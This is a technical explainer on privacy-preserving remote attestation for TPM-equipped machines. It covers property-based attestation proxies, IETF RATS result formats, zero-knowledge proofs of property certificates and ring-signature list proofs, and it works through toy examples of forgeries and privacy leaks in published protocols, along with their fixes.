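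The signed message in this proposal does not name the issuer. If the host supplies the issuer's key, a dishonest host could therefore invent an issuer, sign a certificate for its own compromised configuration, and receive a valid answer from the TPM. Including the issuer's key in the signed message would prevent this, because the verifier could then see whose certificate the TPM had accepted.

The chip also compares the certificate with final register values and does not read the event log. An issuer would therefore have to certify complete configurations, losing the advantage of certifying components separately. Sadeghi and Stüble acknowledged that the extra functions would make the TPM more expensive, but considered the added complexity acceptable compared with that of direct anonymous attestation. The chip would also need support for recognising revoked certificates.

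### The same design in the IETF architecture

A separate service for judging measurements has since become common, though not mainly for privacy. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (Moustafa, Niemi and colleagues, 2023) says industry moved to such services because obtaining reference values and comparing measurements with them is complex. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the IETF's general model of attestation, in which this service is one of the main roles. It is an informational document and does not define a protocol, but other IETF specifications use its terms, which differ confusingly from those used in 2004.

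| Role or message | Poritz and colleagues | Birkholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that attests | Verified machine | Attester |
| Intermediary that judges the measurements | Verification proxy | Verifier |
| Party that relies on the answer | Verifier | Relying Party |
| Quote and event log | Measurements | Evidence |
| Signed answer | Platform property status | Attestation Result |

The IETF's "Verifier" is thus the proxy, and the verifier of the earlier papers is its "Relying Party".

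An attestation result can be a simple yes or no, or a longer set of claims. Birkholz and colleagues note that the evidence is often specific to one vendor's device, while the result can be vendor-neutral. The verifier can then apply one policy to many kinds of device and needs a trust relationship only with the proxy. But it has less control than in the protocol of Poritz and colleagues, where the verifier chooses which issuers to accept for each request. In the IETF architecture, the proxy's owner sets the policy for judging evidence, and the verifier's own policy applies only to the result.

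The architecture also reuses the 2004 solution to the problem of trusting the proxy. A verifier can require the proxy to attest itself before accepting its results, and a device can require the same before sending evidence. Birkholz and colleagues observe that when both sides want this assurance, one side's evidence typically has to be safe to show to an untrusted party, or the exchange cannot begin. A proxy's evidence meets that condition if its configuration is publicly known.

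### Passports and background checks

Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the proxy and receives a signed result. The device can store this result and show it to several verifiers, which never handle the measurements.

In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, which forwards it to the proxy and receives the result. The verifier therefore holds a copy of the measurements, which can defeat the purpose of property-based attestation. In *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, an individual proposal to the IETF, Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026) suggest that the device encrypt the evidence so that only the proxy can read it. They warn that this achieves nothing if the result reveals the same details.

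Poritz and colleagues' protocol falls between the two models. The verifier starts the exchange and gets its answer directly from the proxy, as in a background check, but the machine sends its measurements straight to the proxy.

A stored passport can go out of date. A device might obtain a good result, restart with different firmware, and present the old result. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, address this by combining the result with new evidence:

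1. The device sends evidence to the proxy and receives a signed result that includes its identity and a proof of when the proxy judged it.
2. When the device later contacts a verifier, the verifier sends a nonce.
3. The device's trusted component signs the nonce together with a hash of the result and, where needed, a small amount of new evidence that its state has not changed.
4. The verifier checks both signatures and how much time has passed since the proxy's judgement.

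The new evidence should not include register values, because they would give away the configuration.

Moustafa and colleagues instead obtain a new result for every exchange. Their verifier is a small sensor that checks a phone before sending it data, and can communicate only with that phone. The sensor encrypts a nonce and the phone's identity with a key it shares with the proxy. The phone forwards this to the proxy along with its measurements. The proxy checks that the identity matches the phone that signed the measurements, then encrypts the result and nonce for the sensor, and the phone carries them back. The sensor's part of the protocol takes 6 KB of code, including the cryptography, so even a very simple verifier can use a proxy. However, the phone cannot decrypt the result it carries, so the phone's owner has to trust the proxy not to include more information than necessary.

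### The state of the result formats

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a common format for claims about a device. An EAT is a web token, a compact format for exchanging claims between programs. The format has been an IETF Proposed Standard since April 2025.

The contents of an attestation result are less settled. The draft by Voit and colleagues expired in February 2026, and a new version followed in May, valid until 19 November 2026. It defines eight claims, which cover the device's identity, configuration, loaded programs, file system and hardware, the protection of its memory and its storage, and the source of its external data. The proxy gives each claim a whole number from −128 to 127. Among the standard values, 2 to 31 are favourable, 32 to 95 are warnings, and 96 to 127 mean that the device is untrustworthy in that respect. For example,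 a value of 2 for configuration means that it is known and approved, while 32 means that it has known vulnerabilities. If both apply, the proxy must report 32, because the more serious category takes priority.

Many configurations can receive the same value, so these claims are properties. But they are much broader than the requirements in a property profile, and none of the eight specifically covers rollback protection. Voit and colleagues leave each proxy to publish what kinds of evaluation it performs and do not require it to prove how it reached a value, so two proxies could both report a 2 after quite different tests. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026) proposes a narrower claim, the jurisdiction where a computation takes place. A proxy could report this claim in an EAT regardless of what evidence it had used.

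The draft's identity requirements also conflict with the aim of hiding products. For every category of device, the draft requires the identities of the attesting chip's vendor and of the specific hardware and firmware. The identity of the software build is optional for a machine with a TPM but mandatory for encrypted processes and virtual machines. A result that passes on the mandatory identities could hide a PC's operating system while revealing who made its security chip.

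*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) specifies how to put the eight claims into an EAT. It is also still a draft, and its status page lists it as waiting for another document it refers to. A designer can therefore build on EAT now, but should expect the standard vocabulary for results to change.

### What a verifier can infer from the answers

Even a correct and discreet proxy can reveal a machine's configuration through its answers. For example, if a verifier trusts only one vendor, a yes identifies that vendor. Poritz and colleagues suggest that owners refuse such narrow policies. The decision to refuse should depend only on the policy, because a machine that refused only when the true answer was yes would reveal that answer by refusing.

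Even if the proxy refuses narrow policies, a verifier that can ask repeatedly can identify a machine's manufacturer. Suppose eight manufacturers each certify only their own firmware. The verifier numbers them from 0 to 7 in binary and sends three trust policies, one for each digit, listing the four manufacturers that have a 1 in that position. Manufacturer 5 is 101 in binary, so its machines produce the answers yes, no and yes. Each manufacturer produces a different pattern. The proxy could limit each verifier to one policy, but verifiers could still pool their answers. A single published policy for all verifiers would be safer.

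The list of properties can also identify a configuration. Poritz and colleagues' proxy returns every property it can confirm under the trust policy. Ten yes-or-no properties allow 1,024 different combinations, enough to give each of several dozen firmware releases its own. Poritz and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead send its requirements and receive only a yes or no. This reveals less about the machine but more about the verifier, and they note that companies are often reluctant to disclose their requirements.

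Ounsworth and Tschofenig similarly recommend giving verifiers answers such as "baseline satisfied" instead of a list of component versions, and giving different verifiers separate results. They also suggest formats that let the device show only some of the claims in a signed result, or prove in zero knowledge that its firmware is at least a required version. These measures limit what the verifier learns, but the proxy still needs enough detail to judge the evidence. Ounsworth and Tschofenig consider disclosure to the proxy a risk that a designer can limit and audit but cannot generally remove.

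## Proving possession of a property certificate in zero knowledge

A proxy has to see a machine's measurements to translate them into properties. The protocol that Chen and colleagues published in 2006 needs no intermediary or online issuer. The machine picks the published certificate for its configuration and proves to the verifier that it has such a certificate without showing it, so no outside party sees the configuration during an attestation.

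The proof must show that a genuine TPM measured a configuration and that the issuer certified the same configuration for the property. If the proof didn't show that the two configurations match, a compromised machine could pass verification by downloading a certificate for healthy firmware, since the certificates are public.

### Camenisch–Lysyanskaya signatures

General methods can prove possession of a signature in zero knowledge for any signature scheme. The prover writes the signature check as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logical operations, and proves a statement about the whole circuit. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *A Signature Scheme with Efficient Protocols*, considered this too inefficient for practical use. They designed a signature whose check is a single equation between powers, so a prover can show possession of it with the same masks and answers used to prove knowledge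 of the numbers in a commitment.

Chen and colleagues' property certificates (*A*, *e*, *v*) are signatures of this kind, with the equation

Z = A^e × R₀^cs × R₁^ps × S^v mod n

The issuer multiplies two safe primes, primes of the form 2*p*′ + 1 where *p*′ is also prime, to get *n*. It chooses the other public numbers from the squares modulo *n*. The small certificate from the discussion of issuers follows these rules, since its modulus is 77 = 7 × 11, both 7 = 2 × 3 + 1 and 11 = 2 × 5 + 1 are safe primes, and 4, 9, 16 and 25 are squares.

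Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proved that forging a signature is as hard as solving the strong RSA problem. Ordinary RSA relies on the difficulty of finding a root for a fixed exponent, such as the thirteenth root of a given number. The strong RSA assumption is that, given *n* and a number *u*, nobody can find a root even if they choose the exponent, meaning any *e* greater than 1 and any *v* with v^e = u mod n. This is a stronger assumption because an attacker has more ways to succeed.

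Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's proof shows how to find a root of *u* modulo *n* using a program that can forge signatures when given some genuine ones. The person looking for the root chooses a list of primes in advance, multiplies them to get *E*, and builds the public key from powers of u^E. Signing with a prime *e* from the list requires an *e*-th root of u^E, and u^(E/e) is such a root, so they can answer the program's requests for signatures without knowing the factors of *n*. If the program then forges a signature with a new prime, they can compute a root of *u* from the signature's equation and the exponents they already know. The proof uses a somewhat different argument for forgeries that reuse a prime from the list.

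A certificate's holder can also change its appearance without the issuer's help. The holder picks a random number *w* and computes

Â = A × S^w mod n and v̂ = v − w × e

The extra powers of *S* cancel, so (Â, *e*, v̂) satisfies the same equation. In the small certificate, *A* = 36, *e* = 13 and *v* = 4. With *w* = 2, the masked values are Â = 53 and v̂ = −22, and

53^13 × 4^5 × 9^3 × 16^(−22) mod 77 = 25

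A negative exponent means division, and it appears here only because the numbers are so small. A real *v* has 2,536 bits and *w* × *e* has at most 2,416, so v̂ is almost always positive.

Masking leaves *e* unchanged. Alpár (2014), in *Cryptography fact sheet about Idemix's basic proof techniques*, warns that showing *e* would make every use of the credential recognisable. For property certificates, showing it would be worse, because a verifier could look up *e* in the issuer's published set and learn the configuration. Showing v̂ would also reveal the configuration, because the verifier could check for each published certificate whether *v* − v̂ is a multiple of *e*, which is true for the right certificate and almost certainly not for any other. The host therefore sends only Â and proves in zero knowledge that it knows the remaining values.

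### The steps of an attestation

The verifier needs the issuer's public key, the TPM's public key and the property. An attestation runs as follows.

1. The verifier sends a nonce, which stops the host from replaying an old proof.
2. The TPM picks a random number *r* and commits to its configuration, C = g^cs × h^r mod P. It takes *cs* from its own registers, so the host cannot make it commit to software that the machine has not loaded.
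3. The TPM adds an 80-bit nonce of its own and signs the commitment, both nonces and the parameters *g*, *h*, *P* and *Q*. The signature stops the host from inventing a commitment. Signing the parameters stops the host from substituting a *g* and *h* whose relationship it knows, which would let it open the commitment to any configuration.
4. The TPM passes the signature, the commitment, its nonce and *r* to the host.
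5. The host masks its certificate. Without this step, the verifier could match *A* against the published certificates.
6. The host proves in zero knowledge that it knows four numbers, *cs*, *e*, v̂ and *r*, that satisfy two equations:

   Z / R₁^ps = Â^e × R₀^cs × S^v̂ mod n

   C = g^cs × h^r mod P

7. The verifier checks the TPM's signature and then the proof.

The property is public, so the verifier computes the left side of the certificate equation itself. A host therefore cannot use a certificate for a different property. The same *cs* appears in both equations, which ties what the issuer certified to what the TPM measured.

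The earlier commitment example, with *g* = 2, *h* = 3 and modulus 23, can show how the proof enforces this. The configuration is 5, *r* is 4 and the commitment is 16. For property 3, the left side of the certificate equation is 25 / 9^3, which is 67 modulo 77.

1. The host picks a mask for each secret: 3 for the configuration, 2 for *r*, 2 for *e* and 50 for v̂. It puts the masks in place of the secrets and gets the opening values 53^2 × 4^3 × 16^50 mod 77 = 36 and 2^3 × 3^2 mod 23 = 3.
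2. It hashes the opening values together with the nonces and public values to get the challenge. Suppose this is 2.
3. It multiplies each secret by the challenge and adds the mask. The answers are 13 for the configuration, 10 for *r*, 28 for *e* and 6 for v̂.
4. The verifier receives the challenge and the answers, and recomputes the opening values. It finds 53^28 × 4^13 × 16^6 / 67^2 mod 77 = 36 and 2^13 × 3^10 / 16^2 mod 23 = 3. Hashing them again gives the challenge 2, so it accepts.

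The answer 13 goes into both calculations. If the TPM had committed to configuration 6, the host would need 13 for the certificate and 15 for the commitment, but it can send only one number. A cheating host could pick two different masks that make the answers agree for one particular challenge, but it must choose them before it learns the challenge.

The host sends 13 rather than its remainder modulo 11 because reducing an answer requires knowing the order of the group, and only the issuer knows the order modulo *n*. Unreduced answers could leak information about the secrets, so Chen and colleagues use long masks. The configuration and the challenge are 160 bits each, so their product is up to 320 bits, and the mask is 400 bits.

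### Why the verifier checks the length of the answers

The equations alone do not stop forgery. If a host could use *e* = 1, it would not need to extract a root, since it could choose any configuration and solve for *A* by division. In the small example, a forger who wants a certificate for configuration 6 can use *A* = 37:

37^1 × 4^6 × 9^3 × 16^4 mod 77 = 25

In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the issuer chooses *e* from a narrow range just above 2^367. The host's response uses the difference between *e* and 2^367 rather than *e* itself, and the verifier rejects any response longer than 361 bits. An exponent of 1 is much too far below the range to pass this check.

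Limiting the size of the configuration value blocks a less obvious forgery. If *A* is divided by R₀^j and *j* × *e* is added to the configuration, the certificate equation still holds. The holder of a certificate for configuration 5 can therefore use *j* = 6 to produce one for 5 + 6 × 13 = 83, with *A* = 64. Exponents in the commitment are taken modulo 11, so 83 is equivalent to 6. Without the limit, a host could run configuration 6 using a certificate issued for configuration 5.

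The verifier therefore also rejects any answer for the configuration longer than 401 bits. Chen and colleagues require *Q*, the order of the commitment group, to have more than 402 bits, so different numbers in the permitted range leave different remainders when divided by *Q*. An implementation without the length checks would still accept every honest proof, so ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake.

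The published hash does not cover Â. Including it would add almost no overhead and would follow the usual rule that the hash covers everything the proof refers to.

### What the security theorem covers

Chen and colleagues state that the protocol is secure under the strong RSA and discrete logarithm assumptions, in the random oracle model. They define security by comparing the protocol with an imaginary one in which a fully trusted party enforces the rules. For every attacker on the real protocol, there must be an attacker on the imaginary one whose results look the same, except with negligible probability.

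The theorem covers unforgeability and unlinkability. Unforgeability means that nobody can produce a proof without a valid TPM on a machine in a certified configuration. Chen and colleagues use unlinkability to mean that the verifier cannot deduce the configuration, which is narrower than the unlinkability that Sadeghi and Stüble required. A verifier can still recognise a machine by its TPM's attestation key unless the TPM uses direct anonymous attestation. The protocol is easy to combine with Brickell and colleagues' direct anonymous attestation scheme because both rely on the strong RSA assumption.

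Anyone who could break the strong RSA assumption could forge certificates for any configuration. If a dishonest host could compute discrete logarithms in the commitment group, it could open the TPM's commitment to a configuration it was not running. The security proof relies on the random oracle model because the host computes its own challenge.

Privacy depends less on these assumptions, because a Pedersen commitment hides its contents however much computing power the verifier has. The masked certificate is slightly weaker because Chen and colleagues choose *w* from numbers of up to 2,048 bits, which makes some values of Â a little more likely than others. A verifier would have to compute discrete logarithms modulo *n* to exploit this bias. Alpár's version makes *w* 80 bits longer, which removes practically all of the bias without lengthening the proof.

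The theorem assumes that the certificates and measurements are accurate. If the issuer certified flawed firmware, or an attacker took over the machine after it started, the zero-knowledge proof would still be valid. An attacker who physically extracted a TPM's signing key could sign a commitment to any certified configuration. Chen and colleagues rely on revoking TPM keys to handle that case.

### Why the owner has to trust the host

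The host knows the configuration, the certificate and the random number *r*, so it can reveal the configuration to anyone, even by sending only *r*. A verifier who learned *r* could compute the commitment for every configuration on the issuer's list and see which one matched. In the small example, with *r* = 4, only configuration 5 gives the commitment 16.

Chen and colleagues therefore require a trusted component within the host, such as a service of a secure operating system, to handle the secrets. The owner relies on this component for privacy, but the verifier does not need to trust it, because the host cannot make the TPM sign a false commitment, open a commitment to another configuration or forge a certificate. A dishonest host can at worst refuse to answer the verifier. *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) builds this division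 into its definitions for a later protocol. The attacker may control the host when trying to forge a proof, but the definition of privacy assumes that the host is honest.

An honest host with a poor random number generator can still leak the configuration. If the host uses the same mask in two proofs, the verifier can recover the configuration by dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the challenges.

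The verifier may also infer the configuration from other evidence. It checks the proof with one issuer's public key, so it always learns which issuer signed, and this can reveal the manufacturer. Chen and colleagues also note that tools such as nmap can identify operating systems by differences in how they respond to network traffic. They treat such leaks as outside the protocol's scope.

### The size and cost of the proof

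Chen and colleagues do not give a total size for the proof, but their parameters determine it almost completely. They do not fix the length of *Q*, so the calculation below uses the shortest they allow, 403 bits. It also assumes that the TPM signs with a 2,048-bit RSA key.

| Part of the proof | Bits |
|---|---|
| Masked certificate value Â | 2,048 |
| TPM signature | 2,048 |
| TPM nonce | 80 |
| Commitment | 1,632 |
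| Challenge | 160 |
| Answer for v̂ | 2,737 |
| Answer for the configuration | 400 |
| Answer for *e* | 360 |
| Answer for *r* | 643 |
| Total | 10,108 |

This is about 1.3 kilobytes, not counting the certificate for the TPM's own key. The size does not depend on how many configurations the issuer has certified, because the proof concerns only one certificate. The parameters date from the time of SHA-1, a hash function with 160-bit output. If the configuration, property and challenge each had 256 bits, as with SHA-256, *e* and *Q* would also have to be longer, but the total would rise only to about 11,000 bits.

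Storage for the certificates grows with their number, at 4,952 bits (619 bytes) each. The full set of 1,024 for the five-component device described earlier takes about 630 kilobytes, small enough that a data-centre server can easily download all of them to hide which one it needs.

A verifier may want proof of several properties at once. If each has its own certificate, the host can use one commitment for all of them, but every extra certificate adds about 5,100 bits for a masked value and the answers for its own *e* and v̂. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also designed their signature for longer lists of values, so an issuer could put several properties into one certificate. The host would reveal the properties the verifier asked about and prove that it knows the others, each of which would add about 400 bits.

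The TPM's work is small and does not depend on the size of the issuer's list. It computes one product of two powers modulo *P* and makes one signature, which an ordinary quote also requires. The host does the expensive calculations modulo *n*. Chen and colleagues report no running times in their 2006 or 2008 paper, so these counts do not show how long an attestation would take on an actual chip.

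### The missing TPM command

In 2006, Chen and colleagues wanted a scheme that worked with existing trusted-computing hardware and left the Trusted Computing Group's trust model unchanged. However, their protocol requires the TPM to commit to the values in its own registers and sign the result. In 2008, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the Trusted Computing Group had specified no command for this. They thought a firmware change would be enough, because TPMs could already generate random numbers, perform exponentiation and sign data.

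The scheme therefore suited the hardware of existing TPMs, but nobody could run it on a TPM as sold. As the 2008 paper also notes, users cannot add their own functions to a TPM's firmware. A manufacturer would have to add the command, and verifiers would need a way to tell which chips had it.

The host cannot replace a TPM-generated commitment to the register values by computing one itself and asking the TPM to sign it, because the signature would show only that the host had submitted some number. An ordinary quote would not reliably hide the configuration, since a verifier could compare its digest of the registers with the digests of known configurations. The TPM2_Commit command, used in direct anonymous attestation, does not commit to register values despite its name.

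A new command would need safeguards that the 2006 description does not specify. If the TPM used the same key to sign data supplied by the host, the host could submit its own commitment and present the signed result as the TPM's. The signed message therefore needs a label that only the new command can produce. If the host can choose which registers to include, the message must also list them, or the host could leave out the register that recorded malicious code.

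The issuer certifies register values in advance, so the included registers must also have predictable final values, as those for early firmware do. Chen and colleagues define the configuration as the part of the system that stays unchanged while the machine runs, so a register that combines thousands of run-time measurements would not fit their definition.

### Versions based on elliptic curves

Much of the proof's size comes from the 2,048-bit modulus. Elliptic curves offer groups in which numbers of a few hundred bits can give comparable security. Some curves also have a pairing, a function that takes two group elements and multiplies their hidden exponents:

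pair(g^a, g^b) = pair(g, g)^(a×b)

A verifier can use a pairing to check a relationship between exponents without seeing them. *Signature Schemes and Anonymous Credentials from Bilinear Maps* uses pairings to build signatures whose holder can prove possession in zero knowledge, with efficiency comparable to that of schemes based on strong RSA.

Several papers use pairings or elliptic curves to make property-based attestation more efficient. Chen, Yu and Chen (2010), in *A Protocol for Bilinear Parings-Based Attestation*, criticised the strong RSA version for its long keys and many computationally heavy operations, and proposed pairings to shorten the keys and reduce the data sent. Chu, Qin and Feng (2011), in *An efficient PBA protocol based on elliptic curves*, argued that existing protocols overloaded the security chip, which slowed attestation and made the chip more expensive to produce.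 They moved the chip's calculations into a small group of curve points and reported much better performance. Chu and Qin (2012), in *a new efficient property-based attestation protocol based on elliptic curves*, aimed to reduce the demands on the TPM further. The 2011 and 2012 protocols both have security proofs in the random oracle model.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An efficient property-based authentication scheme in the standard model*, wanted a proof that did not need random oracles. Their issuer has a secret number γ and publishes g^γ. A certificate contains g^cs, a second value that also depends on *cs*, and

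U = g^(ps/(γ + cs))

The verifier pairs *U* with g^(γ + cs). The factor γ + *cs* cancels, leaving pair(g, g)^ps, which the verifier can compute itself. During attestation, the TPM commits to its configuration and signs the commitment, as in the 2006 protocol, so this scheme also needs the missing command. The host masks the certificate values, and the verifier checks two pairing equations.

The scheme requires the issuer to be online, because the verifier sends it the commitment and the property to check for revocation. The issuer knows a secret factor of the group's order, which lets it cancel the random part of the commitment and identify the configuration. It then checks its database to see whether the certificate is still valid. The issuer therefore learns the configuration in every attestation, as a proxy does.

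A more serious weakness of the certificate equation is that it lets a holder change the certified property. Raising *U* to the power *ps*′/*ps* gives the correct value for any other property number *ps*′. For example, squaring *U* turns a certificate for property 3 into one for property 6. Nothing else in the certificate depends on the property, so the altered version satisfies both of the verifier's equations. Only the issuer's online lookup could catch the change, and only if the issuer checks that it has certified that exact pair. The unforgeability proof by Yue and colleagues does not cover this attack. The 2006 certificate resists it because a different *ps* requires a new root modulo *n*.

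The claimed gain in efficiency is also doubtful. The proof contains six group elements and a TPM signature. The scheme is secure only if nobody can factor the order of the group, so the order must be large. With a 2,048-bit order, the six elements alone take at least 12,288 bits, which is more than the whole 2006 proof, including its TPM signature. Yue and colleagues compare their scheme only with an earlier one based on pairings, and they count operations instead of measuring running times. Their count lists no pairings for their own verifier, although the two equations it checks contain six.

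## Hiding a configuration within an agreed list by a ring signature

A certificate issuer has to sign every approved configuration, and both sides have to trust its judgement. In 2008, Chen and colleagues published a protocol that needs no issuer. The owner and the verifier agree on a list of configurations that both consider acceptable, and the machine proves that its configuration is on the list without revealing which entry. They intended it for two parties who want to communicate privately and have their own views on which software is safe. Parties who cannot judge software themselves can each consult an adviser, so they still don't need an authority that everyone trusts.

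In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the TPM only commits to its configuration and signs the commitment, and the host does the rest. The TPM's work is therefore the same for any list. This requires the same command as the 2006 protocol, one that the TPM lacks. Chen and colleagues rejected a design in which the TPM would receive the list and the verifier's nonce, compare each entry with its own configuration, and sign a 1 if it found a match or a 0 if it did not. The TPM's work would have grown with the list, and a long list would not have fit in its small memory.

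### From list entries to keys

A ring signature shows that it was made with one of several listed keys, without showing which. Groth and Kohlweiss (2015), in *One-Out-of-Many Proofs*, give the example of an employee who reports that a company launders money. The employee signs the report using their own private key and the public keys of colleagues, who need not agree or even know. The recipient can tell that someone at the company signed the report, but the company cannot tell which employee to dismiss.

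In the protocol of Chen and colleagues, the keys in the ring belong to configurations instead of people:

1. The verifier sends a 160-bit nonce.
2. The TPM picks a random number *r*, computes the commitment C = g^cs × h^r mod P, and signs it together with the nonce. It gives the host the commitment, the signature and *r*.
3. For each configuration cs_j on the list, the host computes a public key, y_j = C / g^(cs_j) mod P.
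4. The host makes a ring signature on the nonce under all these keys, with *r* as its secret key.
5. The verifier receives the commitment and both signatures. It checks the TPM's signature, computes the same keys from the commitment and the list, and checks the ring signature.

Substituting the formula for C shows why *r* works as a secret key:

y_j = g^(cs − cs_j) × h^r mod P

If cs_j is the machine's own configuration, the power of *g* cancels and the key is h^r. For every other entry, a power of *g* remains, and the host would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem for *g* and *h* to write the key as a power of *h* alone.

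The earlier toy group has modulus 23, order 11, *g* = 2 and *h* = 3. The machine runs configuration 5, its random number is 4 and its commitment is 16. If the agreed list is {3, 5, 7}, the keys are 16 / 2^3 = 2, 16 / 2^5 = 12 and 16 / 2^7 = 3, where division is modulo 23. The host knows the secret for the middle key, because 12 = 3^4 and 4 is the random number.

A machine running configuration 6 with random number 8 would also produce the commitment 16, and the verifier would compute the same three keys. But this machine's host holds the secret for the key 3^8 = 6, which is not in the ring.

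### Making the signature

Chen and colleagues propose using a ring signature scheme by Abe, Ohkubo and Suzuki. It extends the proof of knowledge described earlier, with its masks, challenges and answers, to several keys. The host signs as follows.

1. It picks a mask, α = 6, and invents challenges for the two keys whose secrets it does not know, c₁ = 2 and c₃ = 9.
2. It computes z = 3^6 × 2^2 × 3^9 mod 23 = 2.
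3. It hashes *z* together with the keys and the nonce. Suppose the hash is 5.
4. The three challenges must add up to the hash modulo 11, so c₂ = 5 − 2 − 9 = −6, which is equivalent to 5.
5. It uses its secret to compute the answer s = 6 − 5 × 4 = −14, which is equivalent to 8.

The signature consists of the answer 8 and the challenges 2, 5 and 9. The verifier computes

3^8 × 2^2 × 12^5 × 3^9 mod 23 = 2

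The verifier hashes this 2 with the keys and the nonce and gets 5 again. The challenges add up to 16, which is also 5 modulo 11, so the verifier accepts. The host could choose two of the challenges, but the hash determined the remaining one, and the host needed the secret 4 to answer it.

### The two theorems

Chen and colleagues state one theorem about forgery and another about privacy. The forgery theorem concerns a machine whose configuration is not on the list, and allows an attacker to control its host but not its TPM. After *q* runs of the protocol, the attacker's chance of having produced an acceptable proof is at most

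q² / 2^160 + ε_TPM + ε_ring + ε_dlog

The first term is the chance that the verifier repeats a nonce, which would let the attacker replay an old proof. This chance is still below one in 10^30 after a billion runs. The other terms are the chances of forging a TPM signature, forging a ring signature and computing the discrete logarithm between *g* and *h*.

The last term covers an attacker who finds a genuine secret for an approved key. Suppose the host on configuration 6, with random number 8, also knew that 12 = 3^4 modulo 23. It could then compute (6 − 5) / (4 − 8) = 8 modulo 11, which is the exponent that turns *g* into *h*, because 2^8 = 3 modulo 23.

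By the privacy theorem, a verifier with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess among the list's entries, provided the host and the TPM are honest. In the toy group, such a verifier could work out that the keys 2, 12 and 3 have the secrets 7, 4 and 1. That would not identify the configuration, because each one on the list fits the commitment with its own secret. The signature also fits all three, because the host would have produced the same four numbers with the first key and a mask of 0, or with the third key and a mask of 6. All these masks were equally likely, so the signature does not reveal which key the host used.

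### A forgery that the proof misses

The forgery theorem assumes that ε_ring is negligible. This is reasonable if each signer creates a key independently, as in the scheme of Abe and colleagues. But in the 2008 protocol, all the keys come from one commitment, and the host knows how they are related. The signature check multiplies the contributions of all the keys into a single number. A dishonest host can therefore choose challenges that make the unwanted powers of *g* cancel.

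The machine on configuration 6, with random number 8 and commitment 16, can do this as follows.

1. The host picks a power of *h* and a power of *g*, here the first power of each, and computes z = 3^1 × 2^1 = 6.
2. It hashes *z* with the keys and the nonce. Suppose the hash is 5.
3. It looks for three challenges that add up to 5 and also satisfy 3c₁ + 5c₂ + 7c₃ = 6 × 5 − 1, both modulo 11. The challenges 10, 5 and 1 do so.
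4. It computes the answer s = 1 − 8 × 5 = −39, which is equivalent to 5.

The verifier computes 3^5 × 2^10 × 12^5 × 3^1 mod 23 = 6, gets the hash 5, and accepts a configuration that is not on the list. The host only had to solve two linear equations, without computing a discrete logarithm. These equations have a solution for any list of two or more entries, and the method also works with full-sized numbers, so the protocol is unsafe to deploy with this ring signature.

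A chained ring signature fixes the problem by giving every key its own equation. An honest host on configuration 5 would sign as follows, including the nonce and the keys in every hash.

1. It starts at its own key, 12, with the mask 6. It computes 3^6 = 16 and hashes this to get the challenge for the next key, say 9.
2. For the key 3, it invents the answer 1, computes 3^1 × 3^9 = 8, and hashes this to get the next challenge, say 2.
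3. For the key 2, it invents the answer 5, computes 3^5 × 2^2 = 6, and hashes this to get the challenge for its own key, say 5.
4. It closes the ring with the answer 6 − 5 × 4, which is equivalent to 8.

The signature consists of the challenge 2 for the first key and the answers 5, 8 and 1. The verifier goes round the ring from the first key, computes 6, 16 and 8, and checks that the last hash gives the challenge 2 again. Powers of *g* from different keys can no longer cancel, because the verifier never multiplies the keys together. The signer could have started from any of the keys, so the privacy argument still holds. The signature is no larger than before.

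A separate weakness is that the TPM's signature may not cover the parameters *g*, *h*, *P* and *Q*. In the 2006 protocol, the TPM signs them along with the commitment, but in the 2008 version it signs only the commitment and the nonce. If the host supplies the parameters, it can replace *g* = 2 with 12. A TPM on configuration 6 with random number 4 would then compute 12^6 × 3^4 mod 23 = 16, the same commitment that configuration 5 produces. The host would know a genuine secret for an approved key, and no ring signature could expose the fraud. The TPM should therefore sign the parameters or have them built in. Groth and Kohlweiss suggest generating such parameters with a public hash function, so that everyone can see that nobody chose them to have a known relationship.

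### What a verifier can still guess

*On privacy of property-based remote attestation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2009) argues that attesting properties does not in itself keep a configuration private, because a malicious verifier can take steps to uncover it. The privacy theorem of Chen and colleagues only compares the verifier with someone guessing at random from the list, and with four entries a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore advise the owner to refuse short lists, but do not suggest a minimum length.

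The verifier may also know that some entries are more common than others. If three firmware releases run on 90%, 8% and 2% of machines, a verifier who always guesses the most common one will be right 90% of the time. The proof makes this guess neither more nor less accurate.

The cryptocurrency Monero shows how much such knowledge can matter. A Monero payment uses a ring signature to hide the coin it spends among decoys, which are other coins from past transactions. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (2017) estimated that guessing the newest coin in the ring identified the real one 80% of the time. The cryptography was sound, but the guess worked because people usually spent coins within days of receiving them, while the software chose many older coins as decoys.

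Monero's developers changed the selection to match real spending more closely. Hinteregger and Haslhofer (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability*, found that after this change the guess did no better than chance on recent payments, though they warn that their sample may understate its accuracy. The owner of a computer has no similar remedy, since putting an obsolete firmware release on a list does not make it popular. Hinteregger and Haslhofer count only the ring members that an observer cannot rule out, and call this number the effective ring size. An owner should judge a list in the same way. A list with 40 entries, 37 of them releases that nobody runs any more, has an effective size of three.

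### Repeated queries

A verifier that may choose the list can find the configuration by asking repeatedly, as with the proxy's trust policies. Each proof is perfectly private, but the verifier learns from whether the machine can give one. With 40 possible configurations, the verifier first proposes a list of 20 and learns which half contains the right one. If it keeps halving the candidates, at most 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1 remain, so six queries are always enough.

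The queries must be about the same machine in the same configuration. Verifiers can link the queries if the attestation key stays the same. Direct anonymous attestation makes linking harder, but a verifier can still link queries it sends over one connection.

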